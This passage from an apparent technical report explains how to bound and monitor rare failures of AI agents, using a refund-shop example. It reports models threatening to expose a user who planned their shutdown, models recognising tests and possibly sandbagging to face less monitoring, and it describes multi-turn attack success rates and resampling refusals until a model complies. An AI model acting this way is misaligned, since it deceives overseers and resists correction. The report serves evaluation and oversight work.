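Littlewood and others later developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, which combines test results with a small amount of such evidence. The assessor states one belief, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose engineers have inspected the payment software and are 90% confident that it makes overpayment impossible. The worst case is that, if they are wrong, the agent overpays at just above the tolerated rate ε, because a higher rate would be easier to detect. If *c* is the initial confidence, then after *n* clean runs the confidence that the rate is at most ε is at least

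*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − ε)ⁿ)

With *c* = 0.9 and ε = 1/10,000, this reaches 95% after about 7,500 clean runs. The rule of three requires 30,000, although its 95% means something different. With *c* = 0.5, the Bayesian method requires about 29,400, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the engineers' confidence. If they were overconfident, the shop will stop testing too early.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

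Counting departures discards information about how close the clean runs came. If a message has a 4% chance of making the agent overpay, the agent will probably pass a single test on it, but the 4% is still a warning. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast how bad the worst message will be in a much larger set. They call the chance that a message produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*, *p*. Their method has four steps:

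1. Estimate *p* for each test message, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular unwanted answer from the model.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of messages that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*. The forecast score for the worst of *n* messages is −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which the assessor converts back to a probability.

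The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest and lowest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. The method assumes the Gumbel pattern, which produces the straight line.

Suppose the line shows that one message in 100 has a *p* of at least 10⁻³ and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 10⁻². Each tenfold increase in the number of messages then multiplies the exponent by 2/3. The forecast *p* for the worst message is 10^(−1.33), or about 4.6%, among 10,000 messages and 10^(−0.89), or about 13%, among 100,000. A test of 1,000 messages might contain none with more than a 1% chance of making the agent overpay, while 100,000 messages in real use would include one that makes it overpay about one time in eight.

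Jones and colleagues tested the method on four versions of Claude, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by far more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

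Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst *p* would exceed 50%. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

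The forecasts assume that the test messages come from the same mix as the real ones, and the experiments never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested more varied messages. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although it extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050.

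They explain that the line can fail because the top scores don't lie on a straight line, or because the test set lacks a rare kind of message. If one customer in 5,000 pretends to be the shop's engineer, a sample of 500 will probably contain none, and the line will then describe only the other customers. Jones and colleagues generated the requests for each substance from one instruction, so their sets were probably more uniform than real traffic, which may be why their forecasts were less often too low.

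Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast is accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A model could also make its worst failures easy to forecast by failing more often, so the main version of the method blocks any training signal that would raise a risk score. Without that restriction, training could produce something like the forty-turn agent.

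Another way to measure a rare behaviour is to make it more common. *Importance sampling* draws runs from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weights each run by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered refund agent overpays in 100 of 500 runs, and those 100 runs have an average weight of 0.0005. The estimated rate for the original agent is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this approach for harmful answers, drawing runs from a model steered towards them. The tester needs access to both models' token probabilities. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

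### Repeating the same request

Near misses are common when a request is close to the boundary between what a model refuses and what it accepts. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds (numbers that fix the sampler's random draws) at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all receive the same label.

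Larsen calls this instability, but this report calls it inconsistency. Whether a flip breaks the bound depends on what the bound requires. On average, 24.9% of requests had a flip, but the figure fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as a refusal. Gemma 3 12B was the most consistent model, with flips on 18.4% of requests, but it refused in only 78.5% of its answers. Qwen 3 8B flipped on 27.7% of requests and refused in 92.5% of its answers. If the bound required a full refusal, Qwen would have kept to it more often than Gemma, despite being less consistent.

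Flips were rarer at lower temperatures. At a temperature of 0, between 5% and 12% of requests still had a flip, but the judge caused some of these. Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same answer five times for 154 requests, and for nine of those requests the judge labelled the identical answers inconsistently.

Larsen recommends one sample per request at a temperature of 0, three at low temperatures and ten when the test mixes temperatures. These numbers are based on how often a small sample has the same majority label as the full set, which is the wrong standard for a safety bound. One of Larsen's examples produced ten refusals, seven partly helpful answers and three fully compliant ones. The majority label is "refusal", but the model fully complied 15% of the time. At that rate, a set of three samples would contain no fully compliant answer 61% of the time, and a set of ten would contain none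 20% of the time. A tester needs 19 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A customer can exploit the same arithmetic by sending the request again. For the 454 combinations of model and request that produced full compliance at least once, Larsen found that an attacker would typically need two tries. The refund shop should therefore state in its operating conditions whether a customer can start a new conversation after a refusal, and how often.

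### Searching for departures

If only one in a million possible messages makes the agent overpay, random tests would need about three million runs to find one reliably, but a skilled attacker might find one in an afternoon. In *red-teaming*, people or other AI systems deliberately search for such inputs.

A test that finds behaviour outside the stated bounds proves that such behaviour is possible but doesn't show how often it will happen. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, on how the team closed off the model's other options until the harmful one looked best, though the model could always have accepted its replacement. AISI criticised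 many studies of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, says that safety researchers should ask how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what causes it.

The demonstration is still useful because a tester can use it to decide where to sample. If a red team finds that the refund agent overpays customers who claim to be its engineers, the shop can write 1,000 varied versions of that claim, measure how often they lead to an overpayment, and check its records to see how often real customers make the claim.

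A failed search is harder to interpret because, as Jones and colleagues note, a search in the wrong place can miss a behaviour. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) similarly argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper limit.

A failed search for faults is stronger evidence if the same searchers have found comparable faults before. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that finds ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders to do the same. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports the goal complete in October, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards. However, the company judged its own success. The refund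 shop could test its red team on a small scale by hiding a known fault in a copy of its agent and checking whether the team finds it.

### Testing whole conversations

A test that sends one message and grades one reply can't detect behaviour that takes several turns to leave its stated bounds. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) says that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and recommends testing complete conversations. One AI model plays the user and responds to whatever the tested model writes, so repeated tests can take different paths. In one example, the simulated user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they show an intention to target vulnerable people.

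A conversation fails if any reply in it breaks a limit, so the failure rate per conversation can be much higher than the rate per reply. If 1% of replies break a limit, independently of one another, 45% of 60-turn conversations contain at least one that does. The shop should check which of the two rates a supplier is quoting.

The networking company Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker adapted to the replies. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the attacks' success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single messages to 73% in conversations. The rate for Claude models rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. But Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single messages, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest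 attack success rate of all in conversations, at about 8%. A conversation test can rank models differently from a single-message test, so a buyer can't work out one result by scaling up the other.

The system's settings also mattered. Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 88% of attacks with its reasoning mode off and in roughly half as many with it on. A bound that named only the model would therefore cover two settings with very different failure rates.

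### Models that recognise tests

A test record is evidence about real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. AISI doubted whether this was true of its results for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose the refund agent recognises 90% of tests and stays within its limits whenever it does. Only about 30 of 300 clean runs are then evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises every test, the record provides no upper bound.

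Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour, and that the company admits its ways of measuring this are imperfect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that this *evaluation awareness* may be more common than the company believes. A model might also *sandbag*, or deliberately perform worse on a test, perhaps to hide a dangerous ability and so face less monitoring.

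Testers can remove obvious clues that a conversation is a test, such as customers named Test User or orders numbered 12345. They can also run the same conversations with and without those clues. If the departure rate changes, the clues affect the agent, and the version with them is poor evidence about real use. If the rate stays the same, the clues may have no effect, or the agent may be recognising both versions as tests.

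The shop could also let the agent talk to real customers while a person approves every payment. The agent might still notice the approval step, but the complaints, lies and typing errors would be real. At 10,000 conversations a day, the shop could in three days collect the 30,000 clean runs that the overpayment limit requires, provided it counts every overpayment the agent attempts, including those the person stops.

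## Telling ordinary variation from a departure

Suppose the refund agent breaks a limit in 20 of 1,000 test conversations. It might have a small chance of doing so in every conversation, mishandle two particular kinds of complaint, or become more likely to break a limit with each turn. The model's provider might also have changed the model halfway through the test, or the judge might have misread some transcripts. The shop needs a different remedy for each of these causes, even though they all produce the same total.

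Seven checks help to tell these explanations apart:

| Check | What the shop does | What it can rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze and repeat | Runs the same prompts many times on one fixed version | A change to the agent during the test |
| Measure the judge | Grades the same transcripts again and compares a sample with careful human grading | Departures that exist only in the grading |
| Split the variation | Compares repeated runs of one prompt, then compares different prompts | A few bad prompts that look like random failure |
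| Plot by turn | Counts departures at each turn | A risk that grows during the conversation |
| Disturb | Adds a rude or confusing message and follows what happens next | A lasting change that looks like a brief lapse |
| Lengthen | Runs longer conversations | Trouble that starts just after the old test ended |
| Watch after release | Tracks the agent's behaviour in real use | A later change in the model or the customers |

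The shop should work through them roughly in this order. A plot of departures by turn, for example, is of little use if half the departures are grading mistakes.

### Freeze the version and measure the judge

If the agent changes during a test, the shop can't tell whether two runs differ by chance or because of the change. It should therefore keep everything it controls constant and run the prompts in random order. If the prompts ran in a set order, a change halfway through could look like a difference between the early prompts and the late ones.

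A shop that rents its model can't hold everything constant. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider can change a model's weights, number format or hardware while the service stays as fast and available as before. A simple precaution is to sort the departures by time. If 2 of the 20 came in the first 500 conversations and 18 in the next 500, something has probably changed. If the risk were constant, two or fewer of the 20 would fall in the first half in only about 1 in 5,000 tests.

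To measure the judge, the shop can have it grade the same transcript several times. Any disagreement comes from the judge, because the agent's behaviour is identical each time. A judge can also make the same mistake every time, so the shop needs a sample of careful human grades too. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of runs that a judge flags, here called *q*, gives the true rate, where *s* is again the share of departures it catches and *f* the share of acceptable runs it wrongly flags:

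*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the judge flags 30 of 1,000 runs, with *s* = 80% and *f* = 1%. Then *p* is 0.02/0.79, or about 2.5%. The judge caught about 20 real departures, missed 5 and raised 10 false alarms. But if the shop knows *f* only to within 0.2 percentage points, it can't use this judge to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Split the variation within and between prompts

Now suppose the 1,000 conversations consist of 100 opening complaints, with 10 runs of each. If *p*ᵢ is the departure rate for complaint *i* and *p̄* is the average rate, the total variance splits into two parts:

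*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of *p*ᵢ

The average on the right measures how much repeated runs of the same complaint differ, and the variance measures how much the complaints differ from each other. With 20 departures in 1,000 runs, the total variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. All of it is within complaints if every complaint carries a 2% risk, and all of it is between complaints if two complaints always lead to a departure and the other 98 never do.

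Counting the complaints that produced at least one departure gives a quick indication of which case the shop faces. It should expect about 18 if every complaint is equally risky, but exactly 2 if two complaints cause all the departures. An engineer can read those two complaints and look for what they have in common. This is urgent because a customer who discovers one of them can use it to cause a departure every time.

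With ten runs per complaint, equally risky complaints will look somewhat different by chance. The shop can correct for this by subtracting a tenth of the variance within complaints from the measured variance between them. It should apply the split only to departures, because wording and amounts can properly differ between complaints.

### Two agents with the same total

Suppose two refund agents, A and B, each break the limit in 20 of 1,000 conversations, and every conversation lasts 50 turns. A's breaches are spread evenly across the turns, while 19 of B's occur in the last 20 turns.

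Chance is a poor explanation for B's pattern. If every turn carried the same small risk, each departure would have a 20/50 = 0.4 chance of falling in the last 20 turns. The chance that at least 19 of 20 do so is

20 × 0.4¹⁹ × 0.6 + 0.4²⁰ ≈ 0.00000034

or about 3 in 10 million. This calculation assumes that the tester chose to look at the last 20 turns before seeing the results. A tester who tried all 49 places to divide the conversation should multiply the figure by up to 49, but it would still be less than 2 in 100,000.

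The agents' equal totals therefore support different claims about other lengths:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Departures in turns 1–30 | 12 | 1 |
| Departures in turns 31–50 | 8 | 19 |
| Rate over 30 turns | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Rate over 50 turns | 2% | 2% |
| Forecast for 100 turns if the latest risk per turn continues | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Forecast for 100 turns if B's risk keeps rising | – | About 20% |

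For A, the chance of getting through 50 turns without a departure is 0.98. If the risk stays the same, the chance of getting through 100 is 0.98², or about 96%. For B, the figure is 6.6% if the risk after turn 50 stays at its average for turns 31 to 50, and 20% if the risk starts near zero at turn 30 and grows by the same amount every turn. Nineteen departures are too few to say with confidence which is closer, and B could also get abruptly worse at turn 60.

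B is better for a shop that can hand conversations to a person at turn 30. A looks better for a shop that needs 100 turns, but its 4% is a forecast, because no conversation in the test went beyond turn 50.

In real use, conversations end at different times, so the shop should divide the departures at each turn by the number of conversations still running. Even then, the risk could rise because the customers who remain at turn 45 are unusually angry or persistent. To separate this from the effect of length, the shop would need a test in which every conversation runs to the end.

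### Disturb the agent and lengthen the conversation

The plot shows when B departs from its limits but not why. The agent may have lost an early instruction, a long argument may have worn down its resistance, or it may have switched suddenly, in the way Johnson and Huo's formula describes.

The shop can test whether a disturbance has a lasting effect by copying conversations and continuing the copies differently. Suppose it makes two copies of each of 200 conversations at turn 25, adds an abusive message to one and an ordinary message to the other, and follows both for ten turns. If the agent becomes curt at once in 30% of the copies with the abusive message, but five turns later is still curt in only 2%, the same rate as in the ordinary copies, it is back within its bound on tone. If it is still curt in the 30% at turn 35, the disturbance has had a lasting effect. The shop should use simulated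 payments in these tests.

A LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, suggests a related way to find the cause of a failure. The tester puts the relevant information back into the conversation just before the decision. If the agent then behaves properly, the post attributes the original failure to lost context. If not, the tester gives the agent an explicit way to ask for more information, in case it acted without checking. The post attributes any remaining failures to faulty values. It predicts, without testing, that lost context explains most failures in long tasks.

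For B, the shop could repeat the $200 limit at turn 30 in half of the conversations and insert an irrelevant message of the same length in the other half. If late departures nearly disappear only in the conversations with the reminder, the leading explanation becomes that the agent had lost the instruction. This wouldn't prove it, because a reminder might also help an agent that still had the instruction but had started to give in to pressure.

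The shop then has to run the longer conversations. In 1,000 conversations of 100 turns, the forecasts in the table imply about 40 departures for A, and about 66 or 204 for B. These counts would typically vary by 6 to 13 by chance, so a test of this size can distinguish between the forecasts, but it still can't support a claim about conversations of 200 turns.

### Control charts

Tests before release can't rule out later changes. Factories have the same problem when a machine wears out or a supplier sends different material. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart devised the *control chart* to monitor the manufacture of telephone equipment. He distinguished *chance causes*, the many small influences that always make results vary, from *assignable causes*, such as a worn tool, which someone can find and remove.

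The shop could plot the share of conversations with an overpayment each day. If the past average is *p̄* and there are *n* conversations a day, the chart's *control limits* are

*p̄* ± 3√(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*)

Suppose the agent has been overpaying an average of 20 of its 10,000 customers a day. The limits are then about 7 and 33 overpayments. Chance alone would push the count above 33 on only about one day in 370, so a day with 40 is worth investigating, while a day with 25 probably is not.

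Control limits are based on what the agent usually does, so an agent can stay within them and still fail the shop's requirement. An agent that overpays about 20 customers every day is "in control", even though the shop tolerates only one a day. Since no single day is unusual, the shop won't fix the problem by investigating one day's errors and has to change the agent instead.

The chart can also correctly detect a change when the agent hasn't broken its limit. If the shop starts to sell more expensive kettles, the average refund might jump from $45 to $60, far outside the chart's control limits, without any refund exceeding the agent's $200 limit.

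The formula for the control limits also assumes that every day has the same mix of customers. If fraudsters prefer weekends, the daily counts will vary more than the formula allows, and the chart will produce false alarms on Saturdays. The shop can compare Saturdays with other Saturdays or calculate the limits from the day-to-day variation it has seen.

### Detecting a change as it happens

A Shewhart chart judges each point separately, so it reacts slowly to small changes. If the average rose from 20 overpayments a day to 25, the chart would take about 20 days on average to show a count above 33. The *cumulative sum*, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up the evidence from several days. If *x* is today's count, the shop updates a running total *S* by the rule

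*S* ← max(0, *S* + *x* − 22)

and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 24. At the old average, *S* tends to fall back towards 0. At the new one, it grows by about 3 a day and sets off the alarm after roughly nine days. False alarms are no more common than with the Shewhart chart.

Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* for applying this kind of monitoring to deployed language models. The operator turns each completed interaction into a score, such as whether the model refused a request, and sets an alarm threshold that balances false alarms against delay in detection. The scores don't have to be independent, but the method must account for users adapting to earlier answers. Xie adds that, after an alarm, the operator may have to suspend old guarantees until it has new evidence for them.

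Another problem is that checking the data repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If the shop ran a separate test every day with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 79% chance of at least one within 30 days. A *sequential test* keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a fixed level however often the shop checks the data.

One such test starts with a score of 1. After each conversation, the shop multiplies the score by the probability of the result if the overpayment rate is 1 in 1,000, divided by its probability if the rate is 1 in 10,000. An overpayment multiplies the score by 10, and a clean conversation multiplies it by about 0.9991. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Two overpayments in the first 1,000 conversations would bring it to about 41, so the shop could stop and raise the alarm. This test compares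 the agent with the shop's requirement, so to detect a change, the shop would instead compare the agent with its own past behaviour.

Leshin and colleagues use sequential evidence of this kind in Stability Monitor, a system that watches rented models from the outside. Every few hours, it sends 800 short requests based on a fixed set of prompts and converts the answers into lists of numbers. For each prompt, it calculates

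2 × (average distance between an old and a new answer) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

The result for each prompt is close to zero if nothing has changed. The system adds up these results across prompts, then shuffles the old and new answers together many times to see how often chance produces a total at least as large.

The researchers tested the method on a model they ran themselves. It detected changes in model family, version, supporting software and number format at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They also monitored several companies' services for the same open model, Kimi K2. One company's service triggered an alarm at nearly every check, while the service run by the model's developer never did.

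Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a cheaper method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts on which a model's top two tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter the first word of its answer. Five such prompts, with three answers to each, are enough for a check. They monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the provider had replaced a model with an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year.

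Early warning is well worth that. According to Chauvin and colleagues, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak but went undetected for weeks.

Both methods detect changes in the model but not departures. Leshin and colleagues use "stability" to mean only that the spread of answers to fixed prompts hasn't changed. The nearly tied prompts are deliberately oversensitive, so a change that no customer would notice may set off an alarm. The shop should treat an alarm as a reason to repeat its tests of the bounds. It also needs to monitor real conversations, because fixed prompts can't reveal a change in its customers.

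A monitor can miss a slow change if it keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour. Suppose the overpayment rate rises by 0.2% of its value each day. It will double in a year, but on any given day it will be only about 3% above the average of the previous 30. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) shows how to keep the reference data fixed and still control false alarms over any number of checks. It also proves that the size of the reference sample limits how well any method of this general kind can detect changes, so the shop should collect a large sample before release.

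Xie, however, cites work on groups of agents whose learning may make a fixed reference inadequate. The shop could reasonably update what it counts as normal behaviour for such an agent, provided it leaves the $200 limit unchanged.

### How consistent are a model's errors?

Splitting variation within and between prompts is also the basis of a much-discussed claim about how advanced AI will fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models tend to fail in the same way every time or differently each time. For each question, they used the decomposition

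error = bias² + variance

*Bias* measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is total variance divided by total error across all questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and close to 1 if its answers are right on average but scattered.

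Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. The model chooses A in 18 of 30 attempts and B in 12. If each answer is written as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the other three, the average answer is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). The squared bias is the squared distance from this average to the right answer, which is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their average, which is 0.48, or 60% of the total error of 0.8. For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main results use a logarithmic measure of distance, but squared distance gave a similar pattern.

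The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. On two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), they sampled three answers with each of ten different sets of example questions. They also used SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models.

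Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, on every kind of task. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also split attempts at the same question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but averaging can't undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as a payment.

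*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on LessWrong, offers a different explanation for the results comparing long and short attempts. A model may be able to justify more of the answer options with a long chain of reasoning than with a short one, in which case the pattern would come from the questions rather than from how models reason. The experiments don't rule this out, though it is less clear how it would explain the same result on SWE-bench, which has no answer options.

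The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose noisily on the hardest ones. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar upward trend on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the result for longer tasks as the most robust finding.

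### From inconsistent errors to "industrial accidents"

Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper infers that future AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents (due to unpredictable misbehavior)" but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely "incoherent" by this measure, yet he sees no reason to conclude that it won't pursue goals against his interests.

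Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that such a model would be in a much better position, because its bad behaviour would be less likely to stay the same across copies and over time. He stressed that the paper is about what errors look like, not how common they are. He defended the paper but apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post, which the team revised.

Applying the measure to the refund agent's limits makes the problem clearer. Count a departure as 1 and a clean run as 0, so that the target is always 0. If the agent departs at the same rate *p* on every prompt, the squared bias is *p*², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance share is

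*p*(1 − *p*) / (*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)) = 1 − *p*

An agent that breaks the limit in 90% of conversations has an error-incoherence of 10%, one that breaks it in 2% has 98%, and one that breaks it in 1 in 10,000 has 99.99%, so the safest of the three has the highest score. If the 2% instead comes from two prompts in 100 that always cause a departure, the score is 0. The measure can show whether failures are concentrated in particular prompts, but the shop needs the departure rate to know whether the agent stays within its limits.

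High variance can also occur without any departures. The varied refund agent's answers have plenty of variance if the target for a broken kettle is a refund of exactly $45, but if the target is to stay under $200, the agent has no error to divide into bias and variance. A commenter on RobertM's post similarly pointed out that a perfect player would look incoherent in games where the best strategy is to choose moves at random.

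Disagreement between runs also doesn't show that behaviour within a run is aimless. If GPT-6 Astra's 29.2% rate of supply-chain attacks applied equally to every task in AISI's tests, variance would account for about 71% of the error. But each completed attack required a series of steps that worked together. One of the paper's authors, responding to RobertM, accepted that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper did not study whether errors within a single transcript are consistent with each other.

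Sohl-Dickstein says that a model deliberately hiding a bad goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an unwanted outcome. Replying to a similar argument, RobertM says that such a model could look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. If it did, the test would contain no errors from the hidden goal for the decomposition to classify.

The study is good evidence that errors vary more between attempts on longer tasks, at least for models from 2025. It didn't measure harm, and most of its tasks had a known right answer, so it is weak evidence about whether accidents or wrong goals will cause more harm. The revised post calls the results only "a piece of evidence" and warns that badly chosen training goals remain a problem.

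Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but rejects the conclusion she thinks organisations will draw from them, that they should concentrate on preventing accidents. Her main concern is a third kind of failure, "epistemic drift", in which a model's answers stay consistent and pass standard checks but gradually correspond less to reality. She argues that a method based on benchmark answers can't detect this in open-ended use. There doesn't appear to be a public reply to her, but the post describing the method also says that it needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can measure about open-ended goals.

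The decomposition does compare answers with a target, so it would register this drift as bias if the targets were up to date. Kinne's objection is strongest when the targets are out of date. Her healthcare example, a study in which 43% of recalls of AI medical devices came within a year of authorisation, is less convincing because a device recalled so soon may have been faulty from the start.

The refund shop could run into the problem she describes without any change to its agent. Suppose it extends its returns period from 30 days to 60 but leaves the old rule in the agent's instructions and test answers. The agent will keep refusing customers on day 45, as it did before. Its variance will be low, it will pass the old tests, and a control chart of its refusals may show little change. The shop will find the mistake only if someone compares the agent's decisions with the current returns policy.

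## Guarantees that do not depend on prediction

The shop uses tests and control charts to estimate what the agent will do next from what it has done. The shop can guarantee some bounds without that estimate. If every payment has to pass through a small program that adds up the refunds and rejects any that would take the total over the limit, the total stays within the limit whatever the agent writes. This proof, like the earlier one that 4*x*(1 − *x*) never leaves [0, 1], requires no forecast.

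### Conditions for a proof

An invariant set *S* proves that a system stays within its bounds if every starting state is in *S*, no forbidden state is in *S*, and no step leads out of *S*. As with the maps, an engineer has to check only single steps. If a controller chooses the actions, *S* has to be a robust controlled invariant set, as described earlier, so that some available action always keeps the system in *S* despite any disturbance in the stated range.

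A *barrier certificate* describes such a set with a formula. It is a function *B* that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

- *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- *B*(*x*) > 0 for every forbidden state
- if *B*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *B*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ 0, where *f*(*x*) is the next state

The system starts where *B* is zero or negative and can never reach a state where *B* is positive, so it never reaches a forbidden state. Some definitions are stricter. For example, *Verification of Quantum Circuits through Barrier Certificates using a Scenario Approach* (2025) requires that *B* never increase along a trajectory.

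*Co-Buchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves that every safe discrete-time system has a barrier certificate. One example is the function *B* that equals 0 for every state the system can reach and 1 for every other state. This function meets all three conditions, but nobody can write it down without knowing which states the system can reach, which was the original question. Finding a certificate can therefore be very hard.

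To check a certificate, an engineer must know the possible starting states, the forbidden states, the rule for each step (or at least outer limits on it) and the range of disturbances. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain that the best method for finding a certificate depends mainly on whether there is a formula for the system's motion and on how many numbers describe its state. In their example, five numbers describe a car on a race track: two for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. The faster the car goes, the further from the edge it must stay, because it needs more room to stop or turn.

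The most exact method in the comparison calculates the safe set on a grid. With 100 values for each of the five numbers that describe the car's state, the grid has 10 billion points, and every extra number multiplies that by 100. For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to act as the certificate, but it is valid only once someone has checked that it meets the conditions.

The shop can use this approach by treating the language model's output as the disturbance. It then has to prove only that the payment software keeps the total within bounds for every possible request, which requires understanding the payment software but not the model. Applying the approach to the model itself looks hopeless, because the model has billions of internal numbers and receives whatever customers choose to write.

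### Runtime assurance

Aviation engineers use the same idea to fly aircraft with controllers that nobody has verified. They call it *runtime assurance*, and a common form is the *Simplex* architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: an unverified controller, a monitor, a backup controller, and decision logic that chooses which of the two controllers to obey. In the version that *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) sets out, each cycle goes as follows:

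1. The unverified controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the backup controller acts instead.

The safe set must contain only states from which the backup can keep the system safe. A monitor that intervened only when the next state was forbidden would act too late, like a driver who brakes one metre from a wall. If the system starts in the safe set, it stays there, because both approved actions and the backup's actions lead to states in the set. This guarantee holds for any unverified controller, including a neural network or a human pilot.

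Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, has a backup controller of this kind. The backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The system checks whether the manoeuvre would still clear the ground if it began a moment later. This requires an accurate model of the aircraft and the terrain, but not a prediction of where the pilot is going.

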